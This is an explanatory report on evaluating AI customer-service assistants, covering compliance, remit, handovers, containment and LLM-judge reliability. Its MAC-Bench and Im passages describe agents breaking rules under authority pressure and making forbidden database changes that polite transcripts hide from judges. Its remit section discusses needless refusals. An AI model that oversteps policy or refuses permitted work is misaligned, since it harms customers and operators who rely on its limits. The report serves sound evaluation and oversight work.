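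The researchers ran 703 conversations in three industries with two designs of agent. One design gave the model the whole procedure in a single long prompt. The other gave it only the current step and used ordinary software to decide which step came next. GPT-4o scored 0.564 with the first design and 0.717 with the second. The smaller GPT-4o mini scored 0.649 with the second design, which was higher than GPT-4o's score with the first. The models are old, and Observe.AI sells the second design, but the result is plausible because a model can't skip the risk assessment if it doesn't receive the next step until the assessment is done. GPT-4o improved most when a tool failed partway through. Its score in those cases rose from 0.511 to 0.857, mainly because the agent stopped when it was supposed to.

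MAC-Bench tests whether agents follow rules when someone pressures them to break one. In *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extracted 847 rules from laws and security standards and used language models to build 4,128 scenarios around them. In a typical scenario, a chief executive might demand a salary report immediately, without the usual access checks. A program or an LLM judge then inspects the full record of the agents' actions, so skipping a required step counts as a violation, as does taking a forbidden one.

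Under neutral requests, the models complied with at least 94% of the rules, weighted by severity. Under combined pressure from authority and urgency, GPT-5 still completed 98.2% of the tasks, but its compliance fell to 35.2%. An older Claude 3 model had the highest compliance, 52.1%, and completed 91.4% of the tasks. Claims of authority reduced compliance the most of the four kinds of pressure tested.

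Zhao and colleagues subtract compliance from success to get a "Machiavellian gap", which was 63 points for GPT-5. Despite the name, an agent can produce this gap without scheming, by losing track of a rule. The subtraction also mixes a share of tasks with a share of rules. An operator would probably rather know how many tasks the agent completed without breaking any rule, which neither share shows.

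Compliance also depended on how the agents were organised. With the same pressure and the same model, GPT-4o, compliance was 72.1% for a single agent that reasoned before each action and 38.5% for a team in which a coordinator delegated the work. The researchers suggest that each agent in the team attended to its own subtask and none to the policy as a whole. Good scores for an underlying model, such as those in Rhodes and Singer's study, therefore don't guarantee that a product built on it will comply.

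### When the rulebook is unclear

Yao and colleagues rewrote their benchmark tasks until they believed each had only one correct outcome, and ran every retail task more than 40 times to find suspicious ones, but some errors remained. Sierra has since corrected many of the older tasks, though *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark, reports that some are still unsolvable or have more than one right answer.

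Most rulebooks have had no such treatment. The furniture shop accepts returns only of "unused" furniture, and staff may disagree about whether a customer who sat on the sofa once has used it. A judge's verdict on the assistant's answer then depends more on how the judge reads the rule than on what the assistant said. The shop can easily find ambiguous rules by having two members of staff grade the same fifty answers separately. If they keep disagreeing about a rule, the shop should rewrite it before including it in any score.

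Rules can also conflict. The shop might require the missed-payments warning but also limit chat replies to 50 words, when the warning alone takes 60. Every answer then breaks at least one rule, so the compliance score can't reach 100% however good the assistant is. Someone has to decide which rule takes priority. In one of the handbook tasks, an email from the handbook's author contradicts the handbook, and the request specifies that the email takes priority. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026), which describes a policy format from IBM, recommends recording exceptions and versions along with the rules and checking the rules for conflicts. Graders need the versions because they have to judge last month's answers by last month's policy.

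Compliance with unwritten policies is even harder to measure. When the shop's assistant explained how to sue the courier, it broke no written rule, so a test built from the rulebook would not have included a prompt about lawsuits. An operator can find such gaps by reading real conversations and noting answers that staff dislike but can't match to a rule. The operator can then either write a new rule or accept the behaviour. Until that decision is made, the answer is neither compliant nor non-compliant, and counting it as compliant on a dashboard will overstate how well the service behaves.

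### From test prompts to live conversations

A prepared test gives each rule the same number of prompts, while customers ask about some subjects constantly and others almost never. To measure compliance with a rule in live use, an operator has to count only the answers to which it applied:

compliance with a rule = answers that obeyed it ÷ answers to which it applied

Suppose the shop's assistant gives 10,000 answers in a week, including 200 about instalments, and 20 of those 200 omit the warning. Its compliance with the warning rule is 90%, because the rule applies only to answers about instalments. Measuring it over all 10,000 answers would give a misleading 99.8%.

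The operator first has to find the 200 relevant answers. A program that searches for the word "instalments" would miss a customer who asked about "paying monthly". If the assistant also tends to omit the warning in those conversations, the measured compliance will be too high. The operator can estimate the size of this error by having someone read a random sample of the answers that the program marked irrelevant. For internal services, it can help to classify the request before the answer. *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) tests how well language models judge whether a user's request complies with a list of the organisation's policies, and reports that they find this challenging.

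Tests also differ from live use because their customers are simulated. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared people with simulated users on the same 165 τ-bench tasks and reported that they behaved differently. In JourneyBench, the simulated customers sometimes invented details or ended the conversation early, which can make an agent fail through no fault of its own.

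Live conversations also have no correct answer to compare against, so operators commonly have an LLM judge read the transcript. Im tested how well such judges catch forbidden actions. Two people labelled 120 conversations from the airline and retail tasks and confirmed 11 in which the agent had changed the database against policy. In one, the agent cancelled a reservation when it should have refused, but the conversation was smooth and polite. The main judge passed at least 10 of the 11, even when it had the policy document. A judge built on a stronger model passed 6 without the document. With it, that judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations.

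A simple program with no language model caught all 11. It checked only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one had occurred. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the benchmark labelled which tasks called for a change, and a live service usually has no such labels. For some rules, though, the operator can work out the correct action from its own records. The furniture shop could list every refund its assistant issued more than 30 days after delivery, and any without a manager's approval would be a violation. This check covers every refund, costs almost nothing and doesn't depend on how pleasant the conversation was.

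Fixed wording is equally easy to check. If the missed-payments warning must always use the same sentence, a program can search for it in every relevant answer, and the shop can keep its LLM judge for rules that require judgement, such as not being pushy. Rules that seldom apply still need prepared prompts. If the shop has a rule about what to tell customers when a cot is recalled, it may go years without a live answer to grade, and it should find out whether the assistant follows the rule before a recall happens.

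## How can inappropriate or unauthorised advice be measured?

The furniture shop assistant's explanation of how to sue the courier could have passed tests of both accuracy and policy compliance. The shop has to define the service's remit, meaning the requests its assistant should answer, before it can count that explanation as a failure.

### Why a true answer can still be a failure

Sometimes an AI service has no authority to give the answer. A shop's AI assistant may explain that an instalment plan spreads the price of a £1,200 sofa over 12 months. It should not advise the customer to take the plan and keep their savings for emergencies, even though that advice might be sound, because the shop knows nothing about the customer's finances and profits if the customer agrees.

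In other cases the user needs a professional, who would ask questions before answering. A solicitor, for example, would ask who hired the courier and what the contract said before suggesting a claim. An assistant can state the law correctly and still give advice that doesn't fit the case. *How AI affects consumer advice* (2026), by ECC Netherlands, a centre that helps people with cross-border purchases, warns that AI tools give general answers and that the centre's own legal advice often differs from them.

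Context can also make an ordinary answer harmful. Suppose a health insurer's customer reports chest pain since this morning and asks how to book an appointment. The assistant gives the right link and mentions a free slot on Thursday. The answer is true, it comes from the insurer's own pages, and the assistant is meant to help with booking, but the customer should be calling an ambulance. Tessa's dieting tips were similarly unsuitable because of who was reading them.

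*Uitspraak 2026-0302* (2026), a ruling by the Dutch financial complaints body Kifid, concerns a bank customer who feared that a dubious company would take money from her account by direct debit. The bank's chatbot offered several ways to prevent this, including blocking the company and moving her balance to her savings account. She moved the money, but the savings account allowed only two withdrawals a month, which she says the bank did not point out, and she did not have full access to her money for eleven weeks. Kifid dismissed her claims. The bank might still want its chatbot to mention the limit next time, so an operator that counts only complaints upheld against it will miss answers like this one.

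### Where one regulator draws the line

In some fields, a regulator has already decided part of the remit. DWF's *FCA concludes its Advice Guidance Boundary Review* (2026) describes a British spectrum that runs from information and guidance, through a new category called targeted support, to regulated investment advice. Since April 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority, or FCA, has let some firms suggest products to customers based on what they would recommend to people in similar circumstances. Here is how the spectrum might apply to a bank's assistant:

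| Kind of help | Example | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Information | "A fund pools many people's money, and its value can fall." | The customer chooses without any suggestion from the bank |
| Targeted support | "We suggest this fund for people with savings like yours and no debts." | The bank designs the group and the suggestion in advance |
| Regulated advice | "Given your income, pension and plans, you should put £10,000 into this fund." | The bank assesses the individual |

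A bank needs the regulator's permission to do what the second and third rows describe, so a sentence that one bank's assistant is allowed to write can be unauthorised at another. According to CMS's *Targeted support*, firms judge whether a suggestion suits the group, but they must not go ahead if they know, or reasonably ought to know, that it may not suit the individual customer. They might know because the customer has told them.

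This makes the line hard to check from the answer alone. A suggestion that was acceptable may no longer be once a customer mentions that she needs her savings for a house deposit in March, so whoever grades the answer has to read the whole conversation. The line also changes over time. When the FCA consulted on simplifying investment advice in spring 2026, it had not yet updated its guidance on which activities are regulated.

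### Two rates for the remit

A service can err by answering a request outside its remit or by declining one within it. Suppose the furniture shop's assistant receives 10,000 requests in a week, of which 200 are outside its remit. It answers 20 of those 200 and declines 490 of the other 9,800.

| | Answered | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the remit (9,800) | 9,310 handled correctly | 490 needless refusals |
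| Outside the remit (200) | 20 cases of unauthorised advice | 180 handled correctly |

"Handled correctly" means only that the assistant was right to answer or decline. The 9,310 answers may still contain errors of fact or policy. Each kind of mistake has its own rate, with its own denominator:

unauthorised advice rate = out-of-remit requests answered ÷ all out-of-remit requests

needless refusal rate = in-remit requests declined ÷ all in-remit requests

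The assistant handled 9,490 of the 10,000 requests correctly, or 94.9%. But its unauthorised advice rate is 20 ÷ 200, or 10%, and its needless refusal rate is 490 ÷ 9,800, or 5%. Dividing the 20 cases by all 10,000 requests would give only 0.2% and hide the problem, as the same method did with the instalment warning.

Either rate is easy to perfect at the expense of the other, as two useless assistants show:

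| Assistant | Requests handled correctly | Unauthorised advice rate | Needless refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's | 94.9% | 10% | 5% |
| One that declines everything | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| One that answers everything | 98% | 100% | 0% |

The last row is more worrying because an assistant with no limits scores higher on overall handling than the shop's assistant. A team trying to maximise that score would therefore have a reason to remove the assistant's safeguards.

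The operator has to balance unauthorised advice against needless refusals. Suppose a stricter instruction would cut the cases of unauthorised advice from 20 to 10 but raise the needless refusals from 490 to 600. Preventing 10 cases of unauthorised advice would then cause 110 more needless refusals, so the instruction is worth adopting only if a case of unauthorised advice does at least 11 times as much harm as a needless refusal. That seems doubtful for tips about suing a courier but quite likely for advice about chest pain.

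The unauthorised advice rate is also very sensitive to mistakes in sorting the requests. If a program finds all 200 out-of-remit requests but wrongly adds 1% of the others (98 requests), the assistant will have properly answered about 93 of those 98. The measured rate then becomes 113 ÷ 298, or 38%, instead of 10%. The shop can correct this by having someone read those 113 answered conversations before counting them, and can check for missed cases by sampling, as with the instalment answers.

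Graders need a rule for replies that fall between an answer and a refusal. "I'm not a lawyer, but you could claim £400 in the small claims court" is an answer, despite the disclaimer. A refusal can also look like an answer. On a page it has since archived, the American consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, described complaints about bank chatbots that gave circular replies and pointed customers to lists of frequently asked questions. If a customer asks why their refund is late and receives a link to the general refunds page, the shop should count that as a needless refusal.

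### Handing over to a person

Some requests are better passed to staff than answered or refused by the assistant. When a widow writes to cancel her husband's order, the assistant could probably cancel it, but a member of staff would be better. These transfers, usually called handovers, are therefore a third outcome to record.

| Request | Answered | Declined | Passed to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to return an armchair | Right | Needless refusal | Wastes staff time |
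| A widow cancelling her husband's order | Risky | Wrong | Right |
| How to sue the courier | Unauthorised advice | Right | Right only if staff can help |

To measure handovers, an operator needs to define when a chatbot should pass a customer to a person. The Dutch consumer and privacy regulators offered some definitions in non-binding draft guidance on 30 November 2026. Welingelichte Kringen's *Vastgelopen in de chatbot?* (2026) reports that a chatbot should hand over after it has failed to understand a few times, and that questions involving illness, debt, death or divorce should go to a person immediately. Staff don't have to be available day and night, but the customer should get an answer within a reasonable time. According to Nieuws.nl's *ACM* (2026), the regulators worry that problems can pile up for someone in debt who gets no clear answer about a bill or a benefit.

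With such a list, the shop can measure how promptly conversations are handed over. A grader marks the first message that called for a handover and counts the messages and minutes until it happened. If a customer mentions a death, the service should probably hand over without replying again. The grader needs to read beyond the first message of each conversation, because a routine question about a delivery date may turn into an account of a divorce. *Customer service chatbots from automation to collaboration* (2026), a doctoral thesis from Utrecht University, similarly recommends keeping people involved when conversations "become complex or sensitive."

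A handover also has to succeed. Suppose 100 customers should have reached a person last week. The assistant transferred 80 of them, 60 of those stayed until they reached someone, and staff solved the problem for 45. None of the three success rates (80%, 75% and 75%) looks alarming alone, but together they mean that fewer than half of the customers who needed a person had their problem solved. The shop should also check whether staff received the conversation so far, since a customer who has just explained a bereavement to the assistant won't want to type it all again.

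Handover rates can mislead in the same way as refusal rates. An assistant that sent everyone to staff would never miss a handover, but it would be of no use to the shop. The shop therefore needs to count unnecessary handovers too, as a share of routine requests.

### Why containment can reward failure

Many operators instead watch how rarely customers reach staff:

containment rate = conversations closed without staff ÷ all conversations

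This metric is easy to compute and closely related to cost, since staff are expensive. But it counts a closed conversation as a success whether the customer got an answer or gave up.

A survey of more than 10,000 panel members by the Consumentenbond, the Dutch consumers' association, suggests that giving up is common. Among those who had used a company's chatbot, 71.2% got no answer or help, 17.7% got partial help, and 10.3% got what they wanted, according to Dagelijksestandaard.nl's *Klantenservicechatbots laten 71 procent van de consumenten met lege handen staan* (2026). Nieuws.nl's *Consumentenbond* (2026) reports that many of the people without an answer then struggled to reach staff or never managed it.

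The association also examined the customer service of 100 companies. It could not find a phone number for 23 of them, and at 34, customers could not immediately tell that they could contact a person.

Imagine a company whose 1,000 chatbot conversations turned out like those in the survey. If none of its customers could find a way to reach staff, its containment rate would be 100%, although the chatbot had fully helped only about 103 people. If the company then added a clear button for reaching staff, and 600 of the 712 people who got no help used it, more people would get help. But the containment rate would fall to 40%, and a manager with a containment target would have to explain that as a failure.

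The survey's percentages are less reliable than its size suggests. Members of a consumers' association's panel may care more about bad service than most people, and they may remember a maddening chat better than a quick answer. Only 14 of the 100 companies clearly disclosed that they used AI, so many of the chatbots may not have used language models. News outlets also disagree about one result. Dagelijksestandaard.nl reports that almost 90% of consumers think chatbots make staff harder to reach, while Hart van Nederland's *Consumenten klaar met chatbots* (2026) reports that almost 90% don't like the idea of chatbots. The first version fits better with the association's own complaint.

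Other surveys give quite different numbers. In the association's 2021 panel survey, 52% had received no answer and 26% a partial one (Bouwer, 2021, *Two-thirds of consumers not satisfied with chatbot*). The apparent decline in performance since then may be because chatbots now deal with harder questions, which staff used to answer. *People ‘Hate’ AI Customer Service Chatbots* (Small, 2026) cites Qualtrics research in which nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit. That is far below 71%, though seeing no benefit is different from receiving no answer.

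The containment rate, the share of conversations that end without reaching staff, counts customers who gave up as successes. This is a flaw even if few customers give up. A better measure is the share of conversations in which the assistant solved the customer's problem without staff. To estimate it, the operator can ask customers whether their problem was solved, check whether they make contact again within a week, and have someone read a sample of conversations. Reading is necessary because some customers are satisfied with a wrong answer, such as an invented discount.

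Bad experiences can also change who uses the service. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March and found that only 27% would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience. If customers with difficult problems leave and those with easy ones stay, the assistant's success rate will rise even though it hasn't improved. The operator should therefore track how many customers choose the assistant when they have an alternative.

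### Letting professionals define a suitable answer

The assistant's remit determines which requests it should answer. Someone still has to define a suitable answer to those requests, which takes professional knowledge in medicine, law and finance. Researchers increasingly ask professionals to write a rubric, a list of specific criteria with points for each. A grader, usually an LLM judge, then checks which criteria the answer meets.

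Suppose a bank has no permission to recommend investments, and a customer asks its assistant which fund to buy. An adviser might write this rubric:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains that it can't recommend a fund | +8 |
| Offers an appointment with an adviser | +6 |
| Explains in general terms how funds differ from savings accounts | +4 |
| Mentions that the value of a fund can fall | +2 |
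| Names a fund that the customer should buy | −10 |

A common way to score the answer is to add the points for every criterion it meets and divide by the positive points available, here 20. An answer that does everything in the first four rows but also recommends a fund, the one thing the bank may not do, scores (20 − 10) ÷ 20, or 50%. A harmless but incomplete answer could get a similar score. An operator would do better to fail any answer that meets the last criterion and use the points only to compare the rest.

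The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation, and GPT-4.1 grades the answers. Good points in an answer can make up for bad ones, as in the bank's rubric. ClinConsensus itself has 2,500 Chinese clinical cases with 30 criteria each. It requires answers to reach a threshold, so strength in one area compensates less for failure in another.

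OpenAI released a successor, *HealthBench Professional*, in April 2026. It covers three kinds of task that clinicians bring to ChatGPT: questions about a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. At least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three phases. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 outperformed human doctors on the benchmark, even when the doctors had unlimited time and internet access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. This result concerns answers written for clinicians, so it can't establish that the same model gives suitable answers on a public health line. For example, a detailed comparison of drug doses that a physician would welcome could be dangerous for a frightened patient.

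Legal rubrics can score whether advice was authorised separately from whether it was accurate. *PRBench* (2025), which covers law and finance, has one category for whether the statements of law are correct and another for whether the answer states its limits and stays within the boundaries on unauthorised practice of law. The shop's advice about the courier could score well in the first category and badly in the second. The finance rubrics include a criterion for whether the answer suits the person's role, such as expert or non-expert.

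Such rubrics are expensive. In *LexRubric* (2026), legal experts first agreed on common standards, then three of them worked on each case in separate rounds, giving each criterion between −10 and 10 points. Each of the three earned $44.10 to $73.50 per case, so one case cost roughly $132 to $221. A hundred cases would cost up to about $22,000, a reasonable expense for a bank but probably too much for a furniture shop.

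Criteria written by a language model may be less reliable than criteria written by experts. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a benchmark in which judges' accuracy rose by about 27% when experts' criteria replaced a model's. It also cites evidence that a model gives inflated scores when it grades with a rubric it wrote itself.

*FinAutoRubric* (2026) reports a contrary result. It uses expert guidance to generate financial rubrics automatically, and three analysts compared these with expert-written rubrics for the same 45 questions. On the 18 questions where the automatic rubric was longer, the analysts preferred it in 39 of 54 judgments and the expert version in 13. But the analysts were in-house and may simply have liked the extra detail, and their preference doesn't show that the automatic rubrics grade answers better.

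The same comparison shows how much professionals can disagree about a standard. Two of the analysts cast all 13 votes for the expert rubrics, so the third never preferred an expert rubric on those questions. On the questions from one benchmark, one analyst's preferences split 11 to 3 and another's split 6 to 6. Their agreement was also less impressive than it looked, because two people who each choose the same option 80% of the time at random will agree on 68% of questions (0.8² + 0.2²).

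When several experts revise a rubric together, as in HealthBench Professional, the final version can hide their disagreements because it records only what they settled on. An operator that commissions a rubric should therefore ask for the experts' separate first drafts. If a doctor and a pharmacist disagree about whether an assistant should answer at all, that disagreement is more informative than their eventual compromise.

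### Who decides, and for whom?

Professionals can define a suitable legal or medical answer, but the operator chooses the remit and can improve its figures by choosing a smaller one. If most of the shop's 490 needless refusals concerned late deliveries, the shop could declare late deliveries outside the remit. Those refusals would then count as correct, and the needless refusal rate would drop to almost nothing, although customers would get no more help than before. The range of questions that New York's chatbot would answer also appeared to narrow. The shop can reveal such a change by reporting the share of requests inside the remit, currently 98%, next to the two rates. It could also ask customers which questions they expected the assistant to answer.

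An average can also hide large differences between customers. Suppose 9,000 of the shop's in-remit requests are in English and 800 are in Polish. If the assistant declines 360 of the English ones and 130 of the Polish ones, the total is still 490 and the overall rate still 5%, but the rate is 4% in English and about 16% in Polish. Under the Dutch draft guidance, people with disabilities, weak digital skills or difficulty reading and writing should also be able to use a chatbot. Operators often don't know which customers these are, and collecting this information raises privacy problems.

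The shop can test for some differences between users without collecting anything, by sending the same request in English, in Polish, as a neat paragraph and as a misspelt fragment. The service should make the same decision about whether to answer each version. Other differences should change the answer, such as a customer mentioning that the cot is for a baby born two months early.

Translating a test isn't enough to make it suitable for another country, because professional practice differs too. *ClinConsensus* describes HealthBench as globally framed and written in English, with no coverage of guidelines specific to China, so the ClinConsensus physicians worked from Chinese clinical practice. A bank with customers in London and Amsterdam would need separate investment questions for each group, since the FCA's line between information and advice applies only to the London customers.

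## Can the automated graders be trusted?

A person or a program has to read an answer to check whether it is grounded, obeys a rule or suits the customer, and few operators can pay people to read everything. If a member of the furniture shop's staff needs two minutes to grade an answer, grading a week's 10,000 answers takes 333 hours, or about nine full-time jobs. Volumes are larger still in hospitals, where one vendor's software drafts notes for more than a million appointments a week (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026, *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*). An LLM judge can grade an answer within seconds for a few cents, while a person may not get to it for days.

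### What a judge receives and returns

A judge is usually an ordinary language model with a grading prompt. The prompt contains a rubric, the answer with the conversation around it, and the evidence to check it against. The judge returns a verdict, often with a short justification. For the shop's rule against being pushy, the rubric might contain the question "Did the assistant keep promoting a product after the customer declined it?" If it did, the judge would return "yes", with the offending sentence as the justification.

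Operators can also grade answers with ordinary code, with a classifier (a smaller model trained to sort text into fixed categories), or with people:

| Grader | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule in code | Refund dates, word limits, compulsory sentences | Can't interpret meaning |
| Trained classifier | One narrow question asked constantly, such as whether a message concerns instalments | Needs many labelled examples, and new ones when the rule changes |
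| LLM judge | Questions of meaning, since a new rule needs only a new prompt | Its error rate depends on the task, the wording of the prompt and the model version |
| Human reviewer | Serious or ambiguous cases, and setting the standard for the others | Slow and expensive, and reviewers disagree |

### What grading errors do to a rare failure

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity, which is another name for recall, is the share of bad answers that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of good answers that it passes. (Some papers treat a good answer as the "positive" case, which swaps the two names.)

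Suppose 1% of the shop's answers are bad, and its judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bad answers | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 good answers | 495 | 9,405 |
| All 10,000 | 585 | 9,415 |

The judge flags 5.85% of answers, almost six times the true failure rate of 1%, and only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15%, mark real failures. If the true failure rate doubled to 2%, the flagged rate would rise only to 6.7%.

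The same judge is still very useful for finding bad answers. Staff who read the 585 answers it flags will find 90 failures, compared with about six in 585 answers picked at random.

Operators are often told instead how often a judge agrees with people, which is a poor measure of how well it catches rare failures. A judge that passed everything would agree with a perfect reviewer on 99% of the shop's answers. Abou Mrad and colleagues give a similar example of 100 medical notes, five of them unsafe. Their hypothetical judge misses all five and wrongly flags five others, so it agrees with the clinicians 90% of the time but has a sensitivity of zero.

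### Correcting the count

If the operator knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can work back from the flagged rate to the true one. Flags come from bad answers that the judge catches and good answers that it wrongly flags:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

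true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the shop, this gives (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 ÷ 0.85 = 0.01, which is the correct 1%.

But the operator doesn't know the two error rates and has to estimate them from a calibration set, a collection of answers that both people and the judge have graded. The correction is very sensitive to errors in the specificity. If the shop estimates the specificity at 96%, the formula gives a failure rate of 2.2%, but at 94% the result is below zero. An error in the sensitivity matters much less here, since using 80% instead of 90% changes the result only to 1.1%.

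Specificity is hard to measure to within a point. With 200 good answers in the calibration set, the margin of error on a specificity of 95% is about three points either way. The division raises that to about 3.5 points, so the shop would know only that its failure rate is between zero and 4.5%. If staff ignored the judge and graded 200 random answers themselves, the margin on the failure rate would be roughly 1.4 points.

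Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derived a formula for when an LLM judge, corrected for its errors, gives a more precise estimate than using the same number of human grades directly. A judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity does so only if between about 6% and 94% of the answers are good. They also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, and none was accurate enough to improve on human grading alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. For a service that is right 99% of the time, a judge is therefore mainly useful for finding failures, and people should do most of the grading used to estimate how often the service fails.

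The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for the calibration set and the live answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific reviewing, measured a judge on 164 pairs of review comments, then applied the correction to 65,704 pairs on the stated assumption that its error rates stayed constant. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) recommends the formula only when the calibration data are representative and plentiful.

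An operator breaks the assumption most easily when it changes its own model and keeps the old calibration. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. With the same judge, the denominator of the formula, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. When Fiedler used one calibration for both models, one corrected comparison favoured the worse model with high confidence. A method that starts from human grades and uses the judge only to refine them did better in Fiedler's simulations, but it needs new human grades for every model.

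### Can judges find broken rules?

*CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on a task close to the shop's. It uses 318 artificial contact-centre conversations for airlines, health care and insurance, built from real companies' guidelines. To plant violations, the researchers secretly replaced some of the agent's instructions with wrong ones, for example by dropping a required step. They kept the replacements that a test judge had missed, so the violations are harder to spot than a random selection would be. The average conversation contains 3.7 violations.

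The judges received the correct guidelines and had to state, for each of the agent's turns, which guideline applied and whether the agent broke it. The ranges cover the three industries:

| Judge | Compliant turns with the right verdict and guideline | Violations flagged | Whole conversations without a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88–92% | 91–95% | 49–57% |
| GPT-5 | 92–93% | 78–84% | 28–47% |
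| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78–87% | 82–90% | 21–39% |
| GPT-4o | 83–90% | 51–57% | 11–18% |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | 44–49% | 26–32% | 1–2% |
| Qwen3-8B after training for this task | 87–89% | 87–89% | 39–51% |

The scores in the last column look worse than they are because one misjudged turn fails the whole conversation. The second column also understates specificity, because it counts a turn as wrong if the judge correctly found no violation but named the wrong guideline. This was GPT-5's most common error on compliant turns.

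GPT-5's other errors came from being too strict on some compliant turns and too lenient on violations. For instance, it demanded exact wording where the guideline allowed a paraphrase, and it accepted an agent that kept talking when it should have transferred the customer to a person. Telling the judge to be stricter can't fix both problems.

The small model in the last row gave the most encouraging result. The researchers trained it on 1,400 examples from the airline setting alone, and it then flagged more violations than GPT-5 in all three industries. Training for the task was essential, since existing reward models, which score answers according to general human preferences, flagged at most about half the violations. However, the test used the same kind of artificial violations as the training, and real agents may break rules in other ways.

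### The same verdict for different reasons

Running a judge again to see whether its verdict changes is not enough to test it, as *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) shows. The study, from the software company Workday, had four models write performance reviews and career statements for 80 invented employees, producing 320 texts. Each of the four models then judged every text 90 times against yes-or-no questions, for a total of 115,200 judgments.

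The verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time. To compare the justifications, Shergadwala extracted the number, quotation or main claim from each, grouped those that matched, and measured the share in the largest group.

| Question for the judge | Share of justifications in the largest group |
|---|---|
| Is the performance review at most 200 words long? | 19% |
| Is the career statement action-oriented? | 35% |
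| Is its headline a punchy slogan? | 83% |
| Does the review include at least two project examples? | 96% |

For the word limit, a judge might report 185 words in one run and 192 in the next, and pass the text both times, though at most one count can be right. The 35% is less worrying, because a text can contain several action-oriented phrases and the judge may cite a different one each time. The grouping was also strict, so it probably separated some reasons that a person would consider the same.

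Shergadwala set the judges to vary as little as possible but did not measure whether their verdicts were correct, and a stable judge could pass the same bad answer every time. The advice to leave checks such as word counts to code is still sound. An operator that saves a judge's justifications as evidence for an auditor should also check some of them, because a correct verdict may come with an invented reason.

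### How closely judges agree with experts

The largest recent comparison comes from medicine. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, collected 9,217 physicians' scores from seven published studies and had eight models grade the same answers. They compared each model's agreement with physicians to the physicians' agreement with one another:

| Cases | Agreement between physicians | Best commercial judge |
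|---|---|---|
| *NEJM* Healer | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Emergency department | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| *NEJM* case conferences | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Grey Matters management cases | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The best judge matched the physicians on three of the five tasks, but no untrained judge matched them on all five. The choice of judge could make a large difference. On the landmark cases, Gemini reached 68%, GPT-5 30% and Claude 28%. Claude was the harshest of the three on the case conferences and the most lenient on the emergency cases, so an operator can't assume that a judge is strict or lenient in general.

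A little training also helped an open model that a hospital can run on its own computers. After the researchers trained it on between two and 46 cases per task, its agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 points. The smallest training set had only two cases, but they came with 93 graded answers. Putting five graded examples into the prompt instead was unreliable and lowered agreement on one task from 76% to 67%.

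Other studies support using judges more strongly. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), scores from a jury of several models correlated more strongly with the original expert panel's scores than a second human panel's did (0.68 versus 0.40 for diagnoses), although the second panel scored only 30 cases. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) reports that its jury came within one point of clinicians on 79% to 93% of scores, and that it was stricter than they were on clinical safety by almost a point on average.

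Automated judges are not always strict about safety. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an evaluation of a system that advises on children's care, in which judges agreed with physicians when rating safety on a graded scale. Switching to a choice between pass and fail made the judges nearly useless as a safety check, because they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

The evidence is also thinner than the number of papers suggests. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found a median agreement of 83% between AI judges and experts, but only 13 of the studies reported agreement in a comparable form. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 13 of 49 studies used no human experts to check the judge, and 21 used one to four.

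### When the experts disagree

A judge's measured accuracy depends on whose answers count as correct. In one study reviewed by Li and colleagues, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%.

Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, removed part of a patient's message and asked whether a model's answer showed suitable uncertainty. Four automated judges said yes for 66% to 84% of 50 answers, while two independent clinicians said yes for 52% and 70%. Afrasyab emphasises that all four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, but at least one was stricter than the other clinician.

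Some disagreements between reviewers arise because one of them missed something. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports that when two people reviewed 80 test conversations with a food-ordering agent, one flagged 15 and the other nine, with eight in common. In seven of the eight disputed conversations, one reviewer had missed a real defect. Two shop employees who disagree about whether an answer includes the missed-payments warning can settle it by rereading the answer. If they disagree about whether an answer was pushy, both may have a reasonable case, and the shop can only check whether the judge's verdicts fall within the range of its staff's.

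### Blind spots that the judge shares

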